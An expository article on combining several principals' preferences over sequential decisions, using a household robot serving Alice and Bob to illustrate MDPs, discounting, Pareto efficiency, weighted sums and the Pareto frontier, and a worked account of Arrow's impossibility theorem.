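# Pareto Efficiency and Impossibility Theorems for Combining Preferences over Sequential Decisions

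## Preferences over sequences of decisions

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one collective choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting systems. In the field's best-known result, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining the rankings of two or more people over three or more options can meet five conditions, each of which looks reasonable alone. Other theorists have since proved many results of this kind, usually called impossibility theorems.

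Most of the classical theory deals with a single choice, such as an election or the division of a budget. But a committee, a planner or a machine that acts for several parties often faces a long series of choices, each of which changes what is possible later. The parties may differ in what they want, how patient they are, or what they expect to happen. One requirement for any method of combining their preferences is the Pareto condition, under which the group should prefer one plan to another if everyone in it does. Whether a method can meet this requirement along with others depends on exactly what it combines.

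### A robot with two principals

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) mentions a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob. Suppose the robot will serve them for years. Alice and Bob are its principals, the people whose preferences someone has to combine. In other cases, the principals are groups or objectives.

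The household's *state* includes which rooms are dirty, what is in the fridge, how full the robot's battery is, and who is at home. When the robot takes an *action*, the household moves to a new state with some probability. For example, starting the laundry might lead to clean clothes an hour later with probability 0.95 and water on the floor with probability 0.05. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model made of states, actions, and these probabilities, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the kitchen got dirty doesn't affect how long it takes to clean.

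Alice and Bob live in the same house, so they can share one such model and differ only in what they want to happen in it. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) sets up the general problem this way, with common states, actions and probabilities and a separate reward function for each person. A *Markov reward* is a number for each step that depends only on the current state and action. Alice's might be 3 when the robot cooks while she is home and −2 when it vacuums during her phone calls.

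This form is more restrictive than it looks. If Bob doesn't want pasta twice in one week, the value of pasta tonight depends on what he ate earlier in the week, which the current state may not record. A designer can make Bob's reward Markov again by adding the week's dinners to the state, but this makes the model larger.

A *policy* is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that may arise. Some policies depend only on the present state. Others use the past ("Bob chose the film last time, so tonight Alice does"), and some involve randomness, such as a coin flip.

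To compare policies, each principal needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual method multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, usually between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The *value* of a policy for one principal is the expected total:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. The sum can also be written recursively, as the reward now plus γ times the value of what follows.

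Small differences in γ compound over time. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 to her today. For Bob, whose factor is 0.5, it is worth about 0.001. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 to her and 2 to him. Pitis sees no reason to assume that the couple are equally patient, and much of the later difficulty arises when their discount factors differ.

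### Rankings and utility scales

A *ranking* records only which options a person prefers to which others. Suppose Alice prefers a cooking-first policy to a cleaning-first policy, and ranks a repairs-first policy last. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 represent that ranking, as do their squares, 100, 36 and 0, and any other three numbers in the same order.

The two sets of numbers can lead to different choices when chance is involved. For example, Alice might have to choose between cleaning-first for certain and an even gamble between cooking-first and repairs-first. The gamble averages 5 under the original numbers, less than the 6 for cleaning-first, so she should decline it. It averages 50 under the squares, more than the 36 for cleaning-first, so she should accept it. Almost every policy is a gamble of some sort, so numbers used to guide a robot must represent more than the order of preferences.

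John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences allow such numbers. Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, that is, among options that each bring various outcomes with known probabilities. The conditions, the *expected-utility axioms*, are these in words:

- **Ordering.** Of any two lotteries the person prefers one or is indifferent, and the preferences never run in a circle.
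- **Independence.** If the person prefers lottery p to lottery q, then a ticket giving p with some probability and r otherwise is better than a ticket giving q with that same probability and r otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse. No outcome is so terrible that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

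Pitis explains independence by saying that once the lottery has come out on the branch with p or q, the other branch did not happen and should no longer matter. Independence is the most disputed of the three axioms. People in laboratory experiments sometimes violate it (the Allais paradox is the standard case), so the axioms are better read as a standard for choosing well than as a description of how people choose. A person's preferences meet all three axioms if and only if the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

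Building such a function requires choosing utilities for Alice's best and worst options, and her preferences don't determine these two numbers. We can assign 1 to her best option, cooking-first, and 0 to her worst, repairs-first. The utility of cleaning-first is then the probability, say 0.6, at which she is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that yields cooking-first with that probability and repairs-first otherwise. If we assigned 100 and 20 instead, cleaning-first would have a utility of 68, and the new numbers would predict all her choices equally well.

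In general, if V represents her preferences, so does aV + b for any positive a and any b. Her preferences therefore don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale, but they do determine ratios of differences. On every scale that represents her preferences, the step from repairs-first up to cleaning-first is one and a half times the step from cleaning-first to cooking-first.

This freedom is harmless when there is only Alice, but it matters when a robot adds her values to Bob's. Suppose Alice values policies X and Y at 6 and 2, and Bob values them at 1 and 4. The sums are 7 for X and 6 for Y, so the robot should follow X. Doubling Bob's numbers to 2 and 8 leaves his preferences unchanged, but the sums become 8 and 10, so the robot should follow Y.

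Alamdari and colleagues regard this as a major defect of adding rewards. A robot could learn a reward function for Bob by watching him, but however long it watched, it could not distinguish that function from one with every reward doubled, since both lead to the same behaviour.

Only the choice of unit causes this problem. Adding a constant to all of Bob's values changes the sum for every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Using the sum requires an *interpersonal comparison*, here the claim that Alice's loss of 4 in moving from X to Y is larger than Bob's gain of 3. Neither person's preferences contain this claim, so it has to come from somewhere else.

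One could set each person's scale to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best. This also compares the two people, because it treats the difference between worst and best as equally important for both. That comparison would be strange if Bob hardly cares how the house is run while Alice's health depends on it.

Other ways of combining values need other information. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts them by the comparisons that a designer is willing to defend. Choosing the policy that is best for whoever is worst off requires comparing levels, such as judging whether Bob at 4 is worse off than Alice at 6. Multiplying the two principals' gains over a fixed benchmark requires no comparison of units, but someone has to justify the benchmark. If the benchmark is a robot that stays switched off, and both principals value that at 0, the products are 6 for X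 and 8 for Y. Doubling Bob's numbers gives 12 and 16, so Y still has the higher product.

### Four things to combine

An *aggregation rule* turns the principals' preferences into one group preference. In a sequential problem, a designer can apply the rule to several different objects.

The simplest approach is to combine rewards at each step. For every state and action, the designer combines Alice's and Bob's rewards into one, for instance by adding them. The robot then solves an ordinary problem with a single reward function, so standard planning methods apply unchanged.

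Alternatively, the designer can first compute each policy's value to each principal and then combine these **values of whole policies**. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) takes this approach. A welfare function turns each policy's list of values, one per principal, into a single number. That number could be the sum of the values, their product, or the value to the worst-off principal. Choosing among these is a moral decision that data on preferences cannot settle.

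A designer who distrusts the scales on which preferences are measured can keep only each person's ranking of policies and hold a vote. But every policy is a candidate, and with 4 actions available in each of 20 states, there are 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion, without counting those that use memory or chance. Alamdari and colleagues handle this by treating policies as points in a geometric body and measuring volume instead of counting candidates. A policy's place in Alice's ranking is then the share of the body's volume taken up by policies she likes less.

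Finally, Alice and Bob can vote on **actions**, one situation at a time, with no overall plan. This is difficult because an action's value usually depends on what comes after it. Whether Alice wants the robot to buy paint today depends on whether tomorrow's vote will let it paint.

### The same rule at different levels

These choices matter because they can lead to different behaviour, as a small example from Hall and colleagues shows. A controller has to assign a task twice. Each time, it can give the whole task to one person, who bears a cost of 10 while the other bears nothing, or split it, which costs each of them 8. Let the people be Alice and Bob, and the controller a robot assigning a chore it cannot do itself. The aggregation rule minimises the larger of the two costs.

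If the robot applies the rule at each step, it compares 8 for splitting with 10 for not splitting, so it splits both times. If it applies the rule to each person's total over both steps, it compares 16 for splitting twice with 10 for taking turns, so Alice and Bob take turns. Applying the rule at each step therefore leaves both of them worse off than taking turns would, even though the rule is meant to protect whoever bears the most.

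| Plan | Alice's total cost | Bob's total cost | Larger cost at each step, added up | Larger of the two totals | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Take turns | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Alice does both | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Split once, Alice once | 18 | 8 | 18 | 18 | 8 |

A plain sum of costs does not have this problem. Splitting costs 16 per step and not splitting costs 10, so splitting is worse under the sum at either level. Adding across people first gives the same result as adding across time first, provided that both people discount the future at the same rate. But the sum does not distinguish taking turns from making Alice do the chore twice, since both cost 20 in total.

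The result of a vote also depends on whether Alice and Bob vote on whole plans or single actions. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and half a point for every option tied with it. Of the nine possible plans, taking turns, in either order, gets 9 points, splitting twice gets 6, and the others get 8. If Alice and Bob vote on single actions instead, Alice ranks "Bob does it" above splitting and splitting above doing it herself, and Bob ranks them in reverse. Each action then gets 2 points at both steps, so the tie-break decides. If a coin flip decides who does the chore each time, each has an expected total cost of 10, the same as with taking turns, but half the time one of them does the chore twice.

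Taking turns also requires memory. If the state records only that there is a chore to assign, it is the same on both occasions, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot alternate. Hall and colleagues supply the missing information by including in the state the cost each person has borne so far.

### What an impossibility theorem shows

Condorcet found a conflict among seemingly modest demands that is even easier to see. Suppose Alice and Bob have a daughter, Carla, and the three rank cooking, cleaning and repairs as the robot's job for the evening. Alice's order is cooking, cleaning, repairs. Bob's is cleaning, repairs, cooking, and Carla's is repairs, cooking, cleaning. Two of the three prefer cooking to cleaning, two prefer cleaning to repairs, and two prefer repairs to cooking. Whichever job the robot does, a majority would prefer one specific alternative.

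No aggregation rule can therefore meet all three of these conditions: a majority decides every pair of options, the group's preferences never form a cycle, and the rule accepts any rankings people hold. An impossibility theorem has this form, proving that no aggregation rule meets every condition on a list. Arrow's theorem follows the same logic as Condorcet's example but is far more general, because it rules out every method in a broad class, not just majority voting.

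Such a theorem leaves open which condition to drop. The family could drop the majority principle and use the Borda count, which here ties all three jobs at 3 points. They could accept circular preferences and decide each evening some other way. They could also assume that they will never disagree in this pattern.

Scholars have drawn very different lessons even from Arrow's own theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The political scientist William Riker took it to prove that populist democracy is impossible. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone provide too little information for good social choices, which is a reason to admit interpersonal comparisons. Both accept the mathematics but disagree about which condition it was a mistake to require.

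The theorem also doesn't predict how often a rule will fail. The proof needs only one combination of preferences for which the rule fails, and Alice, Bob and Carla may go years without having that combination. The manufacturer sells the same robot to a million households, so it can rely much less on the combination not occurring.

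## Pareto efficiency of single steps and of whole policies

The Pareto condition is the least disputed item on most lists of conditions. Theorists use several versions of it, which differ in how they treat people who are indifferent. For any two policies X and Y:

- **Pareto indifference.** If every principal is indifferent between X and Y, so is the group.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every principal strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
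- **Strong Pareto.** If at least one principal strictly prefers X to Y and none prefers Y to X, the group strictly prefers X.

Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto, because it applies in more cases. Suppose Alice wants the robot to dust the piano and Bob doesn't care either way. Strong Pareto requires the group to side with Alice, while weak Pareto leaves the group free to do anything. The gap between the versions shows up in three simple ways of combining Alice's value V_A with Bob's value V_B:

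| Group's value | Pareto indifference | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_A + V_B | holds | holds | holds |
| V_A alone | holds | holds | fails |
| V_A − V_B | holds | fails | fails |

The last rule would not suit a married couple, but Pitis allows rules like it because some principals may have preferences that the group should oppose. He therefore requires only Pareto indifference. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two plans, Pitis wants the group to be free to choose the plan that the sociopath likes less. If the group ranks plans by a weighted sum of the principals' values, this means giving the sociopath a negative weight. Harsanyi's theorem, covered in a later section, derives such a sum from Pareto indifference and the expected-utility axioms.

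A negative weight can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose X is worth 5 to Alice and 4 to Bob, and Y is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Then V_A − V_B is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the group chooses Y, even though Y is worth 2 less than X to Alice and 3 less to Bob.

These conditions constrain the group's preference, whereas efficiency is a property of a policy. One policy *dominates* another if it is worth at least as much to every principal and more to at least one, and a policy is *Pareto-efficient* if no available policy dominates it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe this as a trade-off in which switching from a Pareto-efficient policy can raise one principal's expected utility only by lowering another's.

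If a group's preferences satisfy strong Pareto, its favourite policy is efficient. If they satisfy only weak Pareto, the only guarantee is that no other policy is better for everybody. Efficiency is a modest standard, since a robot can meet it by doing whatever Alice likes best and using Bob's wishes only to break ties. It also depends on which policies are available, so a policy can stop being efficient when the robot gains memory or the ability to choose at random.

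### Efficient steps, inefficient plan

Suppose that at each of two steps the robot can choose among three payoffs. It can give Alice 3 and Bob 0, written (3,0), do the reverse, (0,3), or compromise by giving each of them 1, (1,1). Neither of the other options dominates the compromise, since each leaves one person with 0, so the compromise is efficient at both steps.

Taken twice, it gives (2,2). Taking turns gives (3,3), which is better for both.

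In the previous section's chore example, a similar result could be blamed on the aggregation rule, but here nobody has chosen a rule. The robot only made sure that each step was efficient, and its policy as a whole was still inefficient. Giving Alice 3 today is bad for Bob today. His turn tomorrow makes up for it, but a comparison of today's options leaves that out.

Discounting weakens the case for taking turns, because one person has to wait. If both people use the discount factor γ, the one who waits gets 3γ, while compromising twice would give that person 1 + γ. Taking turns is better for both only if γ is above 1/2. If γ is below 1/2, no deterministic plan dominates compromising twice.

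Allowing lotteries within a step removes the problem in this example. A fair coin flip between (3,0) and (0,3) gives each person 1.5 in expectation, so the compromise is no longer efficient even at a single step. The only efficient lotteries are those that mix (3,0) and (0,3) alone. Without discounting, using any of these at each of the two steps gives the two people a combined expected total of 6, the most any plan can give, so efficient steps now make an efficient plan.

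But this depends on both steps offering the same trade-off. Suppose that today the robot can give either 4 to Alice or 1 to Bob, and tomorrow either 1 to Alice or 4 to Bob. Serving Bob today is efficient, with or without lotteries, because every alternative gives him less. Serving Alice tomorrow is efficient for the same reason. Together these choices give (1,1), which is worse for both people than the (4,4) they would get if the robot served Alice today and Bob tomorrow.

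No single pair of positive weights for Alice and Bob justifies both bad choices. Serving Bob today is justified only if a unit for Bob counts at least four times as much as a unit for Alice, and serving Alice tomorrow is justified only if a unit for Alice counts at least four times as much as a unit for Bob. If one pair of positive weights justified both choices, the plan would be efficient, because it would maximise the weighted sum of their totals.

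### A sequence of votes

Voting in stages can fail in a similar way. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carla must choose one of four plans, x, y, a and b, and rank them as follows, best first:

- Alice: x, y, b, a
- Bob: a, x, y, b
- Carla: b, a, x, y

They first vote between x and a, and Bob and Carla choose a. They then vote between a and b, and Alice and Carla choose b. Finally, they vote between b and y, and Alice and Bob choose y. The family ends up with y, although all three prefer x to y.

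Each vote was decided two to one, so none went against a unanimous preference. But x was eliminated before y came up, so the voters never chose between x and y, the one pair on which all three agree. The majorities form a cycle like Condorcet's: a beats x, b beats a, y beats b, and x beats y unanimously.

The voters would avoid an inefficient outcome here if they looked ahead. If they know each other's rankings, they can see that b would lose to y in the last round, so a second-round vote for b is in effect a vote for y. Bob and Carla both prefer a to y, so they would keep a in the second round and again in the third. If x survived the first round, it would go on to win, so the first-round vote is a choice between x and a, which a wins. The result is a, which is efficient because it is Bob's favourite. A robot that only asks for a vote at each stage relies on the voters to look ahead.

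### When decisions change preferences

In these examples, people's preferences stay the same throughout. Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, study groups whose preferences change in response to what the group does. Their example is MoveOn, an American advocacy organisation with more than five million members that takes up one cause after another. Campaigning for a cause changes what members think of it, and so affects which cause they want next.

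They model this as a *social choice MDP*. The state is the list of all members' current rankings, and the actions are the causes. After each choice, every member's ranking changes at random, with probabilities that depend on that member's current ranking and on the cause chosen. Even with only three causes and ten members, there are 6¹⁰ states, about 60 million.

A deterministic policy that depends only on the state assigns one winning cause to every list of rankings, as a voting rule does, so classical conditions on voting rules apply to it directly. Parkes and Procaccia classify the Pareto condition as *local* because it forbids certain actions in certain states, whatever the policy does elsewhere. If all members prefer x to y in some state, the policy may not choose y there.

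The designer sets the rewards in this model. The reward might, for instance, be 1 whenever the organisation picks a cause that beats every other by a majority. A policy that earns the most reward may therefore violate the local Pareto condition, and Parkes and Procaccia show how to find the best policy that respects it. Their algorithm gives actions that violate the condition a reward of minus infinity, and merges states that differ only in which members of the same type hold which rankings. If the numbers of causes and member types are fixed, and rewards don't depend on members' identities, the computing time grows polynomially with the number of members.

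In a longer version of the paper, Parkes and Procaccia call the condition self-evidently desirable, since members would be outraged if the organisation backed a cause that they all ranked below another. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, disagree because y may lead to a much better future than x. A policy that maximises long-run welfare will then often choose y.

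Suppose x is worth 3 to every member today and y is worth 2. Tomorrow's best available cause is worth 1 to each member after x and 5 after y. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total value to each member is 3.9 when starting with x and 6.5 when starting with y. Enforcing the local condition would leave every member worse off by 2.6.

The objection refutes the condition if members rank causes only by how much they like them today, for the same reason that taking turns beats compromising twice. But if their rankings already include the consequences they foresee, a policy that chooses y overrides their considered judgement. Tastes also change, and the 5 measures satisfaction by preferences that members don't have yet and would acquire if y were chosen. A policy can get a high total by making people easier to please, and today's members might unanimously reject such a policy if they could see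 the whole policy.

Kulkarni and Neth apply the Pareto condition to the reward function instead. They prove that a reward function meets it, along with three other conditions, exactly when it ranks the alternatives in each state by the sum of members' utilities. This still doesn't guarantee an efficient policy. If utilities are never negative, the square root of the sum ranks alternatives in the same order as the sum, so it also meets the conditions. Suppose the policy must choose between giving each of two members 2 tomorrow for certain and taking an even chance of giving both 0 or both 5. Both members should prefer the gamble, which is worth 2.5 to each on average. But the reward is √4 = 2 for the safe option and averages about 1.58 for the gamble, so the policy that maximizes it chooses the safe option. Using the sum as the reward avoids this.

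### The Pareto frontier and its weights

If preferences stay fixed, each policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with its value to Alice on one axis and its value to Bob on the other. The points of the efficient policies make up the *Pareto frontier*.

Critch and Russell assume that the robot can also randomise over whole policies. Before the first step it picks X with probability p and Y otherwise, then follows the chosen policy to the end. The value of this mixture to each person is pV(X) + (1 − p)V(Y). The set of achievable points, U, therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which means that it is convex.

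It follows that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum w_A V_A + w_B V_B, with weights that are not negative and not both zero. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Let v be the point of an efficient policy, and let B be the set of all points that are better than v for both people. B is convex, and no point of B is achievable, because v is efficient.
2. Some straight line separates two convex sets that have no point in common. So there are weights, not both zero, under which no point of U has a larger weighted sum than any point of B.
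3. Neither weight is negative. If Alice's were, one could pick a point in B with an enormous value for Alice, and its weighted sum would fall below that of points in U.
4. Points in B can lie as close to v as one likes. Hence no point of U has a larger weighted sum than v.

With more than two principals, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

The weights describe the rate at which Alice's value can be traded for Bob's along the frontier near v, not whose interests matter more. Doubling all of Bob's utilities halves his weight but leaves the same policy efficient. So the result doesn't supply the interpersonal comparison needed to choose among efficient policies. It also doesn't establish whether the robot can keep using the same weights as it learns more. Critch and Russell show that it often can't if the principals hold different beliefs.

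In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a shared discount factor, the set of achievable values is a *polytope*, a body with flat sides and finitely many corners. It can be derived from another polytope, which Alamdari and colleagues use for voting on policies. Each point in that polytope records the share of discounted time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. A person's value is, up to scale, the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the person's reward for that combination. This calculation is linear, so it maps the polytope of shares to a polytope of values.

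Two further facts make the frontier easier to search. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) relies on the fact that policies that ignore the past, but may randomise, can reach every achievable combination of values. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers problems that concern long-run average costs. It proves that if a designer's objective always improves when one principal gains and no other loses, a mixture of at most K efficient deterministic policies is optimal for K principals, so Alice and Bob need at most two.

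### Zero weights

Conversely, if every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is efficient, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum.

This argument fails when a weight is zero. Give Alice weight 1 and Bob weight 0, and suppose two policies each give Alice 10, the most she can get, but the first gives Bob 5 and the second gives him nothing. Both maximise the weighted sum, but only the first is efficient. Critch and Russell claim in their lemma that a policy is efficient *if and only if* it maximises a sum with non-negative weights, which is slightly too strong.

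Requiring the weights to be strictly positive corrects the lemma for the finite problems that Critch and Russell consider. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the set of achievable values is a polytope, as it is in these problems, every efficient point maximises a weighted sum whose weights are all strictly positive. At an efficient corner of a polytope, a separating line with a zero weight can be tilted so that every weight is positive.

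A problem can fall outside this safe case when people have different discount factors. Suppose the robot serves either Alice or Bob at every step, forever, and being served is worth 1. Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. Always serving Bob is efficient, since any other policy makes him worse off. At step t, serving Alice adds w_A × 0.9ᵗ to the weighted sum, and serving Bob adds w_B × 0.5ᵗ. The ratio of Alice's term to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, so if Alice has any positive weight, there is a step after which the robot should serve only her. Always serving Bob therefore maximizes the weighted sum only if Alice's weight is zero. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) also discusses efficient points that no strictly positive weights support, and describes them as not "proper".

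Che and colleagues give a test for efficiency that works for any closed convex set. The test maximises one weighted sum, keeps only the points that tie for the best, then maximises another weighted sum among those, and so on. Weights can be zero in earlier rounds but must all be positive in the last. A point is efficient exactly when it survives some such sequence, and the sequence never needs more rounds than there are principals. In the example with the two policies worth 10 to Alice, the second round would count Bob's value and discard the policy that gives him nothing.

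### What weighted sums miss

The proof needed randomisation to make the set of points convex. Without it, there may be no weights that select an option, even if no sure option dominates it. The compromise (1,1) in the earlier single step with (3,0) and (0,3) is an example. If Alice has weight w and Bob has weight 1 − w, the compromise always scores 1, while the other two options score 3w and 3(1 − w), the larger of which is always at least 1.5.

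*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows this with a bandit problem, in which the decision-maker repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options and the state never changes. A designer who tries every weighting finds only what *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for each choice of weights. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), that set is enough if the user's eventual objective is a positively weighted sum. But a designer who wants the best result for the worst-off person without randomizing between options should pick the compromise, which no weighting will find.

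If the robot may flip a coin, missing the compromise loses no expected value, because the coin flip is better for both. But with equal weights, (3,0), (0,3) and every mixture of them score 1.5, so a planning algorithm that returns any one of the maximisers may well return (3,0) and give Bob nothing. The even mixture is only one of the tied options, so the designer needs another criterion, such as the product of the values, to choose among them.

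Tossing a coin is not always acceptable either. Parkes and Procaccia require deterministic policies, partly because the conditions they study are not well defined for random choices. Also, if Bob loses the toss, he gets 0, whereas the compromise would have guaranteed him 1. With two steps and patient principals, taking turns gives each person an average of 1.5 per step without randomness, if the robot can remember whose turn it is.

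## Arrow's theorem and the conditions it sets against each other

Arrow's theorem is about rules that use only rankings. It takes a fixed, finite set of principals and a fixed set of options. Each principal ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties, and the list of everyone's rankings, called a *profile*, is all that the aggregation rule has to work with. In their standard form, Arrow's conditions on the rule are these:

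- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every profile. There are 13 ways to rank three options when ties are allowed, so for Alice, Bob and Carla the rule must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- **Social ordering.** The group preference is itself a ranking. It is *complete*, meaning that it covers every pair of options, and *transitive*: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
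- **Weak Pareto.** If every principal strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** If every principal ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the group does too.
- **No dictatorship.** There is no principal whose strict preference always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that with at least two principals and at least three options, no aggregation rule meets all five.

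IIA is the hardest condition to picture because it compares two profiles. Suppose that on Monday the family has the rankings from Condorcet's example, in which Alice prefers cooking to repairs and the other two prefer repairs to cooking. By Tuesday, Alice and Carla have moved cleaning to the top of their lists, and Bob has moved it to the bottom of his. Nobody has changed their mind about cooking and repairs, so under IIA the group's preference between the two must be the same on both days.

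### The conditions of 1950 and 1963

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow used a different list of conditions, with *positive association* and *citizens' sovereignty* in place of the Pareto condition. Under positive association, an option that rises in people's rankings while nothing else changes cannot lose a comparison it was winning. Under citizens' sovereignty, no group preference is fixed regardless of what people want.

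Arrow derived the Pareto condition from citizens' sovereignty, positive association and IIA. Citizens' sovereignty guarantees that there is some profile in which the group prefers x to y. If x is then moved to the top of everyone's ranking, the group still prefers x to y by positive association. Everyone now prefers x to y, and nothing else about the profile matters to this comparison, by IIA. So the group prefers x to y whenever everyone does.

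In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow assumed weak Pareto directly. This change makes the theorem stronger because positive association is no longer needed. However, the later version has a stronger domain condition than the 1950 paper, which required only that the rule handle a sufficiently wide range of rankings. J. H. Blau criticised the original theorem and revised it. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism but thought it less serious than it looked, and objected that Blau's version rested on much stronger assumptions.

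### From unanimity to a dictator

The 1950 proof covers two people and three options. A later style of proof works for any finite number of people. A *coalition* is any set of principals, and it is *decisive* for x over y if the group prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever the other principals prefer. By weak Pareto, the coalition of all principals is decisive for every pair. The later proof shrinks this coalition until only one principal is left.

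It begins by showing that a coalition that wins once against everyone else wins always. Suppose that in some profile all members of a coalition prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group prefers x to y. Take a third option z and a new profile:

- The members rank x first, then y, then z.
- Everyone else ranks y above both x and z, and may rank x against z in any way.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle this profile. IIA implies that the group still prefers x to y, because nobody's ranking of those two has changed. Weak Pareto implies that the group prefers y to z, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. The outsiders could rank x against z in any way, so IIA implies that the group prefers x to z whenever the members do, which means the coalition is decisive for x over z.

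A similar profile shows that the members are decisive for z over y. The members rank z first, then x, then y, and everyone else ranks both z and y above x. The group prefers z to x by weak Pareto and x to y as before, so it prefers z to y. Repeating the two arguments with the options in different roles shows that the members are decisive for every pair.

Now take a decisive coalition with at least two members and split it into two parts, A and B. Give everyone the following rankings, which have the same pattern as Condorcet's example:

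| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | x | y | z |
| Part B | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

The whole coalition prefers y to z, so the group does too. If the group also prefers x to z, it agrees with part A even though everyone else prefers z to x, so by the previous argument part A is decisive for every pair. If the group does not prefer x to z, then by completeness it ranks z at least as high as x. Since it prefers y to z, transitivity implies that it prefers y to x. Only part B has that preference, so part B is decisive for every pair.

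Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive. With finitely many principals, the process ends with a single person, who is a dictator.

The argument relies mainly on IIA. If a group of voters gets its way on a pair of options in one profile, IIA implies that it gets its way in every profile where each voter ranks that pair the same way. The argument also needs a third option, because with only two, majority rule meets all five conditions, at least when there are three or more voters.

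### Giving up one condition at a time

For each condition, there is a rule that violates that one and meets the other four.

The family can relax **unrestricted domain** by using majority rule only for choices on which their preferences follow a suitable pattern. Suppose they are setting the thermostat to 17, 20 or 23 degrees. Alice likes the house as warm as possible and Bob as cool as possible. Carla likes 20 best, then 23, then 17. These preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point on a common scale and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority rule always produces a ranking. The median voter's favourite ranks first, which here is Carla's 20 degrees.

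With an even number of voters, ties can make the group preference intransitive. Suppose Carla is away, Alice now ranks the settings 20, 23, 17, and Bob ranks them 17, 20, 23. Their votes tie between 17 and 20 and between 17 and 23, yet both prefer 20 to 23. Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which could be the manufacturer's default.

But the family then has no rule for other kinds of disagreement. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the three jobs along a line makes the rankings in Condorcet's example single-peaked. Nobody with single-peaked preferences over three options can like the middle one least, but in that example each job is somebody's last choice.

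Assuming that people are selfish does not avoid the impossibility either. Arrow imagined two people dividing ten units each of two goods. The first person might get 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, with the rest going to the second person. Even if both care only about their own share and always want more of everything, either could rank these three divisions in any order, so the theorem still applies. With a single good, selfishness would determine each person's ranking and the impossibility would disappear.

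Majority rule without any restriction on preferences violates only **social ordering**. The family cannot rely on it to identify the best option, because in a cycle every option loses to another. The outcome of a series of votes can then depend on their order.

We could instead require only the group's strict preferences to be transitive. The *unanimity rule* meets this weaker requirement. Under it, the group prefers x to y if everyone does, and is indifferent otherwise. If Alice's order is x, y, z and Bob's is z, x, y, the group prefers x to y but is indifferent between z and each of them. This gives each person a veto and leaves almost every real disagreement unresolved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Allan Gibbard proved that all rules of this type are oligarchies, in which some set of people get their way when they all agree, and any one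 of them can block a strict preference that goes against their own.

A fixed ranking built into the robot at the factory violates only **weak Pareto**. It is complete and transitive, it never changes, and it makes nobody a dictator. But it ignores what everyone wants, so the robot might clean when all three people would rather it cooked. Arrow associated such rules with the Platonic belief in a social good independent of people's desires.

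If the rule copies Alice's ranking, only **no dictatorship** fails. Alice would still count as a dictator if Bob and Carla influenced the ranking of pairs between which she is indifferent. If the domain is restricted, a dictator need not have any real power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest to him. Under majority rule he is never on the losing side, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he only follows others. Unrestricted domain excludes such cases because it includes profiles in which Zelig disagrees with both of the other members.

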